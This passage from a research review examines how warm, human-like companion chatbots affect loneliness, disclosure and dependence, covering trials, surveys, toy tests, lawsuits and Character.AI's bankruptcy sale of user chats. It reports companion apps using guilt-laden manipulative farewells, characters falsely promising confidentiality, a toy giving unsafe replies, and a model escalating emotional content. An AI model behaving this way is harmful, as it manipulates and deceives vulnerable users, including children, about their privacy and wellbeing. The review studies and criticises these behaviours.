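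The four outcomes were loneliness, time spent socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences). In the revised version of the paper, neither the assigned mode nor the assigned type of conversation significantly affected any of them.

The first version reported more effects. Voices seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness while tending to lower dependence. The findings about heavy users were weaker than they looked, because people became heavy users after they were assigned to their groups. If an engaging voice attracts different people to long sessions than text does, the heavy users in each group are not comparable.

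The null result doesn't rule out a small effect from an expressive voice. About 327 people used each mode, so a simple comparison of two modes would reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more, or somewhat smaller ones after adjusting for starting scores. An expressive voice could also have a larger effect on people who use it for much longer, since average use was only a little over five minutes a day.

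In every condition, people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. People who trusted the chatbot more or found it more socially attractive also scored higher on dependence and problematic use. Heavy use may have caused some of these problems, but lonely people also had more reason to keep talking. Adjusting for initial loneliness only partly solves this, because someone whose partner left in the second week might become lonelier and use the chatbot more even if the chatbot had no effect on loneliness.

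Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it also can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one.

### Turning warmth up and down

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied human-like design much more strongly. The researchers, mostly at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, took a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, and found a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship. Moving the model's activity along this direction made it express more personality, humour and emotion, claim lived experience, disclose more about itself and show more investment in the user. In symbols,

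$$h' = h + \lambda v,$$

where *h* is the model's normal internal activity, *v* is the direction and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the model was at its warmest, at 0 it behaved normally, and at −1 it was cold and formal. The researchers used this method partly because users cannot easily talk a model out of it, as they might with a written instruction.

The main trial had 2,028 adults chosen to resemble the UK population. Each got one of five doses and talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised the topic (personal and emotional matters, or UK policy) and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

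The table compares people who had the two warm models with people who had the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Gap fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpfulness | +0.2 (not significant) | Gap stayed much the same |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warm models |
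| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warm models |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 | |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 | |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | |
| Seeing the model as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | No significant change |

Participants were randomly assigned to models, so these differences are causal, unlike those linked to usage time in the MIT trial. But the comparison was with a deliberately cold chatbot, and switching from an ordinary chatbot to a warm one would probably have a smaller effect.

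Attachment peaked at the moderate dose of 0.5, and both attachment and liking were lower at 1. Under the first section's simple model, disclosure could rise and then fall as an agent becomes more human-like, and attachment follows that pattern here. Kirk and colleagues compare the aversion to the warmest model with the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They also scored 100 language models released from 2023 to 2025 and estimated that the median model from 2025 had a dose of 0.28, a little over halfway from neutral to the dose that caused the most attachment. Commercial chatbots were also getting warmer each year.

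A month of warm conversation also raised people's belief that AI systems really are conscious or have feelings by 4.9 points, whereas a single conversation had no significant effect a month later. In the ten-country research by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, people who spent a few minutes with a friendlier chatbot did not see it as more conscious either. Single-session experiments may therefore miss changes in belief that appear after longer use.

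### Wanting more without getting more

Kirk and colleagues borrow from addiction research the distinction between liking an experience and wanting to repeat it. The two usually go together, but a person can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. On average, their results fit this pattern. People tired of the warm models, yet became sadder about ending conversations and wanted more AI companionship than people who had used cold models.

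Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Dependence should become visible at that point, but the timing means sadness did not build up steadily. At the end, 44% of participants spent extra time saying goodbye to the model. Goodbyes were most common at the moderate dose, but the warm and cold groups overall did not differ significantly, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model. Almost 16% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other doses.

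The researchers classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their wanting rose while their liking fell. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people given a warm model rather than a cold one. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies a rate of about 21% with cold models and 25% with warm ones. The estimate rises to one extra case for every 11 people when comparing those who discussed emotional matters with a warm model to those who discussed policy with a cold one, or roughly 27% instead of 18%.

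The classification depends on a person's trends over a month, not on whether they missed work or lost friends, so these aren't clinical cases. The test for the first estimate was one-sided, for an increase only (*p* = 0.025). A two-sided test would put that estimate right at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The estimate for both conditions together has much stronger statistical support (*p* = 0.002).

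People benefited little from warm models despite their attachment to them. Warm models improved mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or on social health, which combined loneliness and social connection (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects over four weeks.

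Emotional conversations left people's emotional health slightly worse than political ones did, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues think this is more likely a missed benefit than a harm, since people who talked about emotions for a month were no worse off than people who had a single conversation. These two groups came from separate studies, and the researchers did not randomise people between them, so the comparison is only suggestive.

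### Trials against other activities

Researchers need a comparison group doing another activity to tell whether a companion chatbot does more than occupy people's time. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to talk to the companion chatbot Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. After one and two weeks, the Replika users had a stronger wish for company than the word-game players, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the study.

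People who wanted company more at the start attributed more human qualities to Replika (*ρ* = 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect match in rank order), but loneliness was almost unrelated to how human they found it (*ρ* = 0.03). This fits the doubts about chronic loneliness described in the first section, and suggests that the wish for company matters more than loneliness in how human Replika seems. People who saw Replika as more human also reported a better effect on their relationships. But they showed no greater change on the separate social health scale, so most of the benefit they reported may have been perceived rather than actual.

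Guingrich and Graziano also tested whether effects were larger for vulnerable users, defined by mental health conditions, loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism and social health. The 31 vulnerable users reported no greater impact than the 47 others. With groups this small, the study would usually miss a difference of less than about 0.65 standard deviations, so the result is only weak evidence that vulnerable users are not affected more.

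*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, the companion chatbot. That counts against the idea that all companion chatbots are addictive. However, participants had not sought out a companion, and the researchers paid them bonuses for daily use and asked them not to tell Replika anything sensitive. If people become dependent on a chatbot by confiding in it, the trial removed much of the cause.

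Other studies have found that chatbots reduce loneliness. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that an AI companion did so over a week of daily use, apparently in large part because people felt heard. De Freitas had taken up the question in 2022, after Replika's investors told him that the app made users less lonely, and had built a friendly, caring chatbot of his own (Stanford Social Innovation Review). Fortune (2026) mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. It also quotes the bioethicist Nancy Berlinger, who thinks a chatbot can't replace human relationships but that the relief is "not nothing".

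404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes a randomised trial with 300 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, each student messaged a supportive chatbot, texted a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Loneliness fell by about 2% with the chatbot, 2% with the journal and 9% with the other student. Without the journal group, the chatbot would have seemed to help a little. The larger fall from texting another student is encouraging for universities, which can easily pair up new arrivals, but less useful for a housebound person who has nobody to text.

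As of December 2026, no randomised trial of human-like chatbot design seems to have lasted longer than four weeks, and the newer trials are shorter. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with a model on five consecutive days. One version kept no information about them, one remembered earlier conversations, and one had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire. Changes in closeness came more from repeated use than from personalisation, although what people shared and how they took advice varied with the type of personalisation. Kirk and colleagues also found that memory mostly had no effect. Among models without memory, warm ones seemed more personalised to users than cold ones, by 13 points out of 100.

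During a pilot, Akbulut and colleagues noticed the model escalating the emotional content of conversations, and they changed its instructions to stop this. Their results therefore come from a somewhat safer system than the one they started with.

### Does disclosure lead people back?

A chatbot's warmth might lead to dependence by encouraging users to confide in it, because the relief they get from its supportive replies brings them back to confide again. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a similar vicious circle, in which a companion briefly relieves loneliness without meeting the need behind it. In conversations analysed for *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), users expressed dependence after describing their problems and receiving support.

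In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a longer chain in a survey of 303 people who used Replika or Character.AI, a platform where people talk to chatbot characters. They proposed that seeing a companion as having a mind makes people feel they are in a relationship with it, that this feeling leads to engagement and disclosure, and that these lead to attachment and dependence. Nearly every version of this chain fitted the data. People who disclosed more, or did so more intimately or honestly, also tended to score higher on psychological dependence, which the researchers measured with items adapted from a Facebook addiction scale.

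When Hwang and colleagues considered engagement and disclosure together, however, only engagement consistently predicted dependence. When 110 of these people talked to a plain chatbot once a week for four weeks, engagement predicted dependence every week, while disclosure did not do so consistently. Perhaps disclosure is linked to dependence only because people who are absorbed in conversations also disclose more. Dependence might also lead to disclosure, since someone who already depends on a companion has more reason to confide in it. Hwang and colleagues reversed the two middle steps of their chain, and about half of the paths still held, but a survey in which every answer comes from the same day cannot establish the order.

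In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about twelve months later. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start disclosed more a year later, by 0.28 standard deviations for each standard deviation of intensity. But people who had disclosed more at the start did not use chatbots more intensively later (−0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.07) and were no more likely to still be using them.

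On this evidence, use leads to disclosure more than the reverse. But everyone in the study had used Character.AI for more than a month before the first survey, and half had used it for more than a year. The study therefore couldn't test whether confiding in the chatbot during the first few weeks makes people keep using it.

Continued heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing, partly because heavier users spent less time with people in person. The estimated effects were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, it can't show whether chatbots displaced friends or people turned to chatbots after losing them. Heavy users and people with higher wellbeing were also less likely to return for the second survey. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but could only use what the first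 survey had recorded.

People can also keep using a companion without disclosing more. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) reports a two-week trial in which participants used a companion about as often throughout and rated it as more helpful over time, but their opening accounts got about 3.4% shorter each day, a fall of more than a third over 13 days. They may have learned how little they needed to tell it. Some people also resist when a chatbot pushes for more. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) found that persistent questions about feelings made some of its 22 participants feel pressured.

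The evidence for each link in the loop is uneven.

| Link | Finding | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth to disclosure | People felt slightly more comfortable sharing personal information (+2.5 points) | Causal, self-reported |
| Warmth to feeling supported | People felt more understood (+10.3 points) | Causal, self-reported |
| Disclosure to support and dependence | Users expressed dependence after confiding and getting support | Observed sequence |
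| Personal conversation to reliance | People assigned emotional topics relied on the model more (+8.6 points) | Causal for the topic, not for disclosure alone |
| Disclosure to later use | No link over a year | Correlation |
| Use to later disclosure | Heavier users disclosed more a year later | Correlation |

The result for emotional topics comes closest to testing the middle of the loop, because Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned some people to discuss personal matters. Those people also became more comfortable with sharing, and their lead over people discussing policy grew from 4 points in the first week to 9 in the fourth. They also wanted more AI companionship in future. But the measure of reliance included acting on the model's advice, and a conversation about someone's marriage offers more advice to act on than one about tax policy.

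Disclosure probably can't explain most of the attachment that warmth caused. Warm models raised comfort with sharing by 2.47 points and sadness at ending conversations by 6.04. For the first to account for all of the second, each extra point of comfort would have to add

$$\frac{6.04}{2.47} \approx 2.4$$

points of sadness, which seems implausible. Feeling understood rose by much more and is a likelier route. Comfort is only a stand-in for what people actually disclosed, however, and nobody has randomised disclosure while keeping the chatbot's warmth the same.

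### Distress as a common cause

The correlation between disclosure and dependence could also exist without any loop. A person who is anxious or grieving has more to confide and more need of comfort, so distress could increase both. If distress has a correlation of *r*₁ with disclosure and *r*₂ with dependence, and nothing else connects them, the two will still have a correlation of

$$r = r_1 r_2.$$

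If both were 0.5, for example, disclosure and dependence would correlate at 0.25 in a survey even if discouraging people from confiding did not reduce dependence.

One way to test this explanation is to see which problem comes first. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* describes the same result, almost certainly from the same study, and adds that the wish for escape and social contact mediated the link. Dependence on AI can include relying on it for schoolwork, so the result may not fully apply to companions, although escape and social contact do sound like reasons to use one.

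In a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes also found that neuroticism, the size of a person's social network and problematic use directly predicted loneliness, while the amount of use did not.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), the longest study of loneliness itself, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found mixed results. More social use of chatbots predicted more emotional isolation later, as measured by a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict connection. A single question may pick up changes in mood that a broad scale misses, or it may be noisier. PsyPost quotes the researchers warning against strong conclusions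 because their analyses were exploratory.

Dependence could also plausibly make distress worse. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* suggests that students who feel insecure without AI may keep asking it for reassurance to avoid uncertainty and difficult feelings. That could leave them less practised at coping with either.

Distress as a common cause cannot explain the randomised results. In the UK trial, distressed people were about equally common in the warm and cold groups, and among those who discussed emotions and those who discussed policy, yet attachment and reliance differed. Distress may therefore explain much of the difference in who turns to a companion and confides in it, but the companion's design still affects how attached they become. The trials measured that effect in people from the general population who talked for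 minutes a day. No trial has measured how the design affects people in both high-risk groups, such as a bereaved person who talks to a warm chatbot for hours every night.

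## Observed use, surveys and case records of companion products

Outside a trial, people choose a companion app themselves, use it for as long as they like and may tell it things that no researcher would ask about. Surveys, donated chats, forum posts, product tests and court papers record some of this use. They lack a comparison with similar people who did not use the app, and none separates the effect of the app's persona from the effects of what the app wrote, the user's age or the user's existing distress.

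### How many people want company from a chatbot

Ofcom, the communications regulator, published the latest British figures in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* on 24 November 2026. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives some of the detail. Among children aged 11 to 17, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of the children who use chatbots, 35% do so daily and more than half use them for homework or hobbies. Among users aged 8 to 17, 9% had used one for company or to have someone to talk to.

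Among adults, 64% had used a chatbot in the same period. Ofcom reports that adults also turn to chatbots for companionship, but the 9% figure covers only children who use chatbots. The 9% and 81% figures cover different age ranges, so multiplying them would not give a sound estimate of how many British children seek company from a chatbot.

US surveys that ask about particular uses give similar figures. According to *From Reliance to Overreliance*, about one in 25 US adults uses a chatbot as a companion, and one in ten turns to one for emotional support or advice. Among teenagers, 16% chat casually with chatbots and 12% look to them for support or advice. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which about three quarters of US teenagers had used an AI companion. Both results can be right, because a teenager who once chatted with a fictional character may count as having used a companion without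 ever having wanted comfort from it.

### What people told Character.AI's characters

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Of these, 237 also donated their chat histories, totaling 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages. Only 11.8% of those surveyed chose companionship as their main reason for using the platform, but 51% used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when asked to describe their relationship with their chatbot.

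The chats also suggest that people's stated reasons for using companions don't reliably predict how they use them. When a language model sorted the sessions by theme, 80.3% involved seeking emotional or social support, 68.0% involved romantic role-play, and 30.7% involved role-play about illicit or taboo subjects.

Two of the paper's other figures do not fit together. It reports that 92.9% of donors had at least one companionship conversation, but only 47.8% of donors who had not named companionship as their main use. If *c* is the share of donors who had named it, then even if all of those people had such a conversation,

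$$c + 0.478(1 - c) = 0.929, \quad \text{so} \quad c \approx 0.86.$$

The claim that 86% of donors named companionship is hard to reconcile with the figure of 12% for the whole sample. The broader finding probably still holds, since about 80% of donors who mainly wanted entertainment had also looked for emotional support.

Among conversations with a lot of self-disclosure, 60.8% included emotional distress, 18.0% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use. One user recalled foster parents calling them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". Some of the other disclosures may have been about fictional characters rather than users, because role-play was common and a language model classified the conversations.

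People who mainly wanted companionship had lower wellbeing than other users, by about half a point on what appears to be a seven-point scale. For those people, disclosure also went with lower wellbeing. Each standard deviation of extra disclosure went with a rise of 0.08 points among other users, but among companionship users the change was

$$0.08 - 0.38 = -0.30.$$

This difference was significant when the researchers identified companionship users by their stated main purpose, but not when they used people's descriptions of the relationship. They could not test it with the chat histories because the statistical model did not produce a result.

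Zhang and colleagues accept that cause and effect could run either way. People with fewer close contacts were more likely to seek companionship and disclosed more, and companionship use did not appear to make up for their lack of support. Heavier overall use was associated with higher wellbeing in this survey, but the same team's year-long follow-up linked continued heavy use to lower wellbeing. Whether the association is positive or negative evidently depends on what else the analysis takes into account.

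Only a fifth of those surveyed donated chats, and people with the most embarrassing histories had the most reason to withhold theirs. A survey of current users also misses people who have quit. In the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues found that 108 of the 439 people who returned had stopped using chatbots.

### Signs of overreliance

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (November 2026) looked more closely at a smaller set of chats. The researchers distinguished relying on a chatbot for comfort, which may be harmless, from emotional overreliance, which is compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens a person's own judgment. They recorded harm separately, so that attachment alone would not count as harm.

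Of the 303 Replika and Character.AI users whom Hwang and colleagues had surveyed, 167 agreed to share their chats, and 130 sent more than fragments. After removing transcripts that consisted only of role-play, the researchers had 114 conversations from 110 adults. Five people coded these and found at least one behaviour related to overreliance in 72 conversations (63.2%) and visible harm in 12 (10.5%).

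The first figure depends heavily on how much each person had written. Such behaviours appeared in 9.8% of users' messages. If every message had the same independent chance of containing one, the share of conversations with at least one would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.098)^n,$$

where *n* is the number of messages from the user. That gives 40% for a conversation with five messages and 91% for one with 23. A longer sample of the same behaviour would therefore have made overreliance look more common.

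Many of the histories were also too short to show a habit. Among the 63 donors whose files had usable dates, the median history lasted about two and a half hours. A person can ask for reassurance several times in one bad evening without depending on the chatbot a month later. The harm figure, by contrast, may be too low, because coders could see only what users had typed. Someone who has stopped calling their sister, for example, may never mention it to the chatbot.

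*From Reliance to Overreliance* also describes research on Soulmate, a companion app that closed. Some users treated the closure as the loss of a relationship and reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. This evidence is closer to what researchers mean by emotional dependence, because users reported distress after actually losing access. It does not show how many users were unaffected and switched to another app.

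Forum posts best show how a persona's apparent needs can make people attached to it. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues (2022) analysed 582 posts from a Reddit forum about Replika, written between 2017 and 2021. They found dependence that resembled unhealthy relationships between people. Some users felt that Replika had needs and feelings and that they had to look after it. People who play a video game too much do not usually think the game has feelings, so this form of dependence seems to involve human-like design. But the researchers picked posts relevant to mental health from a forum for enthusiasts, so the posts cannot show how common the problem is. They also cannot show whether a less needy persona would have helped the same people.

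### Guilt at the goodbye

A company can use this sense of obligation to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues tested for this by having a GPT model play a user and chat with popular companion apps. After four exchanges, the model sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the app's reply. Coders sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, which included hinting at a reward for staying and implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot.

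Five of the six apps answered farewells manipulatively, on average more than a third of the time. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never did, so a companion app does not have to make leaving difficult. In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, manipulative farewells increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained this better than enjoyment did. A ratio that large is easier to reach when people who get an ordinary goodbye write almost nothing more. Participants had also only just started using the chatbot.

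Not all of the tactics depend on a human-like persona. A shopping site can also hint that a customer is about to miss something. Guilt does depend on one, because it works only if the user can imagine hurting the chatbot. Horstmann's robot made a similar appeal when it asked people not to switch it off, and most of them switched it off anyway. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year may find such an appeal harder to ignore, but the audit could not test this because it used simulated users.

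### Talking toys

Testers of AI toys have mostly looked for dangerous replies. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tried several conversational toys for its 2025 report *Trouble in Toyland*. A teddy bear called Kumma told testers where to find knives and matches, and in longer conversations it discussed sexual topics. Its maker, FoloToy, then suspended sales. Another toy, the small robot Miko 3, sometimes encouraged testers to keep playing when they wanted to leave.

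The group also found that the toys differed in when they listened, and that one listened all the time. In January 2026, security researchers found that Bondu, which makes talking plush toys, had left more than 50,000 transcripts of children's conversations open to anyone with a Google account. The company fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

These tests show that such failures can happen, but not how often a child would encounter one, because the testers were adults who deliberately tried to make the toys fail. The tests also reveal little about the effect of cuteness. The bear's replies came from a language model that could have given the same answers on a laptop, and nobody compared what children told the bear with what they told a plainer device.

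### Taking empathy for confidentiality

Researchers have to ask people who they thought would see their disclosures, because a transcript shows only what they disclosed. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for mental health support at least once a month. They left the word "privacy" out of their advertisements to avoid attracting people already worried about it, and raised the subject only well into each interview.

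Participants in Kwesi and colleagues' study confused the chatbots' human-like empathy with human-like accountability. They wrongly believed that their chats were protected by the rules that bind licensed therapists, including HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records. HIPAA covers health providers and insurers, but generally not a chatbot used as a therapist. Participants also tended to treat what they disclosed about their feelings as less valuable than their financial or location data. The researchers call this "intangible vulnerability".

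The belief that the law protects these conversations is a clear case of overtrust, and it could harm users even if the chatbot gave excellent advice. A person who withholds a bank card number but describes a past breakdown is protecting the information that is easier to replace. Interviews with 21 people from one online panel cannot show how widespread the belief is. They also do not prove that the chatbot's empathy caused it, since people might assume that the law protects anything related to health. An experiment could test this by giving people warm or neutral replies and then asking them which laws apply.

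### The lawsuits against Character.AI

In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, summarises her complaint, which alleged that an emotionally manipulative, human-like chatbot had drawn Setzer into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, and that he had withdrawn from life offline. Other families followed, and by October 2026 at least seven had sued over suicides or mental health harms, according to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*.

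In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She would treat the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. A trial might have had to decide which claims were about design and which were about expression. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots later that year.

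In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed to settle several of the cases without a trial. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) mentions the settlements. The court formally dismissed Garcia's case that October. A settlement does not establish whether the company caused a death.

Kentucky also sued Character.AI in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the case as the first by a state against an AI chatbot. The state objected directly to human-like design that encourages emotional attachment. Its complaint, quoted in The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*, describes the product as technology that "induces users into divulging their most private thoughts". Kentucky also alleged that the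 company used children's disclosures to improve its models without proper parental consent. These are allegations too, although the company's documentation confirms that it trains models on users' conversations.

Lawyers in a court case can obtain the full chat log and see what a chatbot wrote to a particular child, which a survey cannot show. Court cases are much weaker evidence of how common harm is. If two million teenagers with a suicide rate of 5 per 100,000 a year all used an app that had no effect on that rate, about 100 of them would still die by suicide each year. Deaths among users therefore cannot show by themselves that an app raises the risk, though a log in which a chatbot encourages a suicidal child is alarming however rare it is.

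These cases also cannot show how much the persona mattered. In Garcia's account, a vulnerable 14-year-old boy encountered a romantic character, sexual conversations and harmful replies about suicide all at once. A plain chatbot that gave the same replies might have been just as dangerous, or he might have soon stopped using it. I find the second possibility more plausible because the relationship lasted months, but the case record does not test it.

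### A promise of privacy, and then a sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) records, and set about selling or licensing substantially everything it owned, including its models and its users' conversations. About two weeks later the US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, asked the court to appoint an independent privacy ombudsman. The office said the platform had 12 million monthly active users worldwide, who spent an average of two hours a day on it.

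The Trustee's filing also compares the characters' replies with the company's terms. When a user asked whether conversations were private, the chatbot described itself as "a safe, confidential space" and promised to share nothing without permission. Consumer groups had received a similar answer from a character that posed as a therapist: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." The privacy policy, which the Trustee called "ambiguous", allowed the company to transfer personal information if the business was sold. The company had updated that policy on 1 July, while it was looking for a buyer.

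Both replies may have been accurate about the character, which had no one to pass the conversation on to, but the company kept the transcript, and creditors could sell the company. Users can easily miss this when a persona has its own name and manner, because they seem to be dealing only with the character. A paper form with a company's letterhead at least shows who will receive it. Nobody has measured how many users asked about privacy or how many believed the answer, but Kwesi's interviews suggest that some people would not have thought to ask. Those who believed the answer were probably right that no person was listening, but wrong if they concluded that nobody could read the conversation later.

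On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for its consumer platform. The bid was $10 million plus some liabilities. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the contract named no parent company or investors. The company later disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the bid. By then the Trustee had appointed the court's ombudsman, on 18 November.

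A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI's assets. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) puts the number of American accounts at more than 21 million, of which more than 2.1 million were registered to minors. According to the attorneys general, the chats for sale included sexual exchanges between characters and children, and conversations in which users discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with "therapist" and "physician" characters. Each chat came with the user's profile and IP address, and the sale also covered the risk scores the company had given to users it had flagged.

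The states argued that the contract did not require the buyer to follow the existing privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley she thought the old policy would bind a new owner, although the owner could change its practices with users' consent. Even if she is right, the policy offers limited protection, because it allowed a transfer. Removing names would not help much either because, as Saubestre points out, months of detailed conversation can identify a person without a name.

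In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), dated 2 December, the company named Smirks and Pangs as the winner of the auction, held at the start of the month, with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said user information would pass to the new owner so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but that the accounts of users under 18 and their associated data would not transfer.

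That exclusion is a real concession, but its value depends on how the parties apply it. The states' figure counts only accounts registered to minors, so it may miss a 13-year-old who entered a false birth date. Someone who confided in a character at 16 and is now 19 has an adult account that still contains conversations from when they were a minor. The company's announcement does not address either case.

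Even if the sale excludes the accounts, the models being sold may still contain traces of them. Jones notes that a model can retain personal information from its training data, and that people can sometimes recover it. In two earlier cases, the Federal Trade Commission ordered the makers of a children's weight-loss app and a photo app to destroy both the data in question and the models built from it. Jones wants the bankruptcy judge to consider the same remedy, and the states have asked the judge to keep models trained on sensitive data out of the sale.

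As of 5 December 2026, the court had approved neither sale. It was due to consider both on 7 and 8 December. If it approves them, the company expects to complete the deals around the end of the month. Adults who log in afterwards should find the same characters with the same names, and be able to continue their old conversations. The screen might not show that a different company now holds them.

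## Design rules the evidence supports in high-risk settings

Character.AI's users learned who might buy their conversations long after they had typed them, too late for better design to help. The rules in this section are for designers who can still change their products, in four settings where mistakes can cause serious harm: mental-health screening and support, children's products, dementia care, and interviews by officials or insurers.

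The value of disclosure depends on the setting. A care home may want residents to talk for company, without anyone recording them. In an insurance interview, extra disclosure can help the insurer and hurt the claimant, even if it is true. A rule that made all machines warmer or colder would therefore be wrong in some settings.

The table grades the evidence for eight rules. A rule has experimental support if researchers varied what it governs and measured an outcome the rule is meant to change. It has indirect support if the evidence covers only part of the argument for the rule or comes from uncontrolled records. The other rules rest on ethics, which can be reason enough to follow them.

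| Rule | Grade | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Say truthfully who can see the answers | Experiment | People were less guarded when they believed no human was listening, even if that was false |
| Do not resist goodbyes | Experiment | Manipulative farewells kept people typing |
| Match apparent competence to real competence | Experiment for wording, indirect for appearance | Doubt in the first person made people more accurate |
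| Avoid claims of feelings or lived experience | Indirect | Warm models that made such claims increased attachment, but they differed in other ways too |
| Collect and keep little | Indirect | Leaked toy transcripts and the Character.AI sale |
| Test with the intended users | Indirect | Children went along with robots that adults resisted |
| Pass serious disclosures to a person | Ethics | A duty to respond to someone who asks for help |
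| Limit cuteness where it serves data collection | Ethics | Fairness to people who may not notice the microphone |

### Who is listening, and what they keep

The interview experiments with virtual humans suggest that a false promise of privacy can lead people to disclose information they would otherwise have withheld. This supports a rule that systems tell users truthfully who can see what they say.

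Patients may disclose less when a clinic is honest about who sees their answers, but the drop will probably be smaller if the clinic explains that nobody is listening now and that a nurse will read the answers this afternoon. Patients then still have the relief of talking without someone there to judge them. An insurer should tell claimants that their answers go to the person deciding the claim, and expect them to be more careful.

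Some users will ask the character who can read the conversation. A language model can make up a reassuring reply, as some of Character.AI's characters apparently did, so the operator should write the answer and make the system give it word for word.

A conversation that the operator has deleted cannot leak, and creditors cannot sell it. But operators sometimes have good reason to keep even very sensitive records, because a bereaved parent or a court may need them. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text of Adam's Law, which California passed in September 2026 to protect children who use companion chatbots. If an operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep, for at least three years, the records that show the danger.

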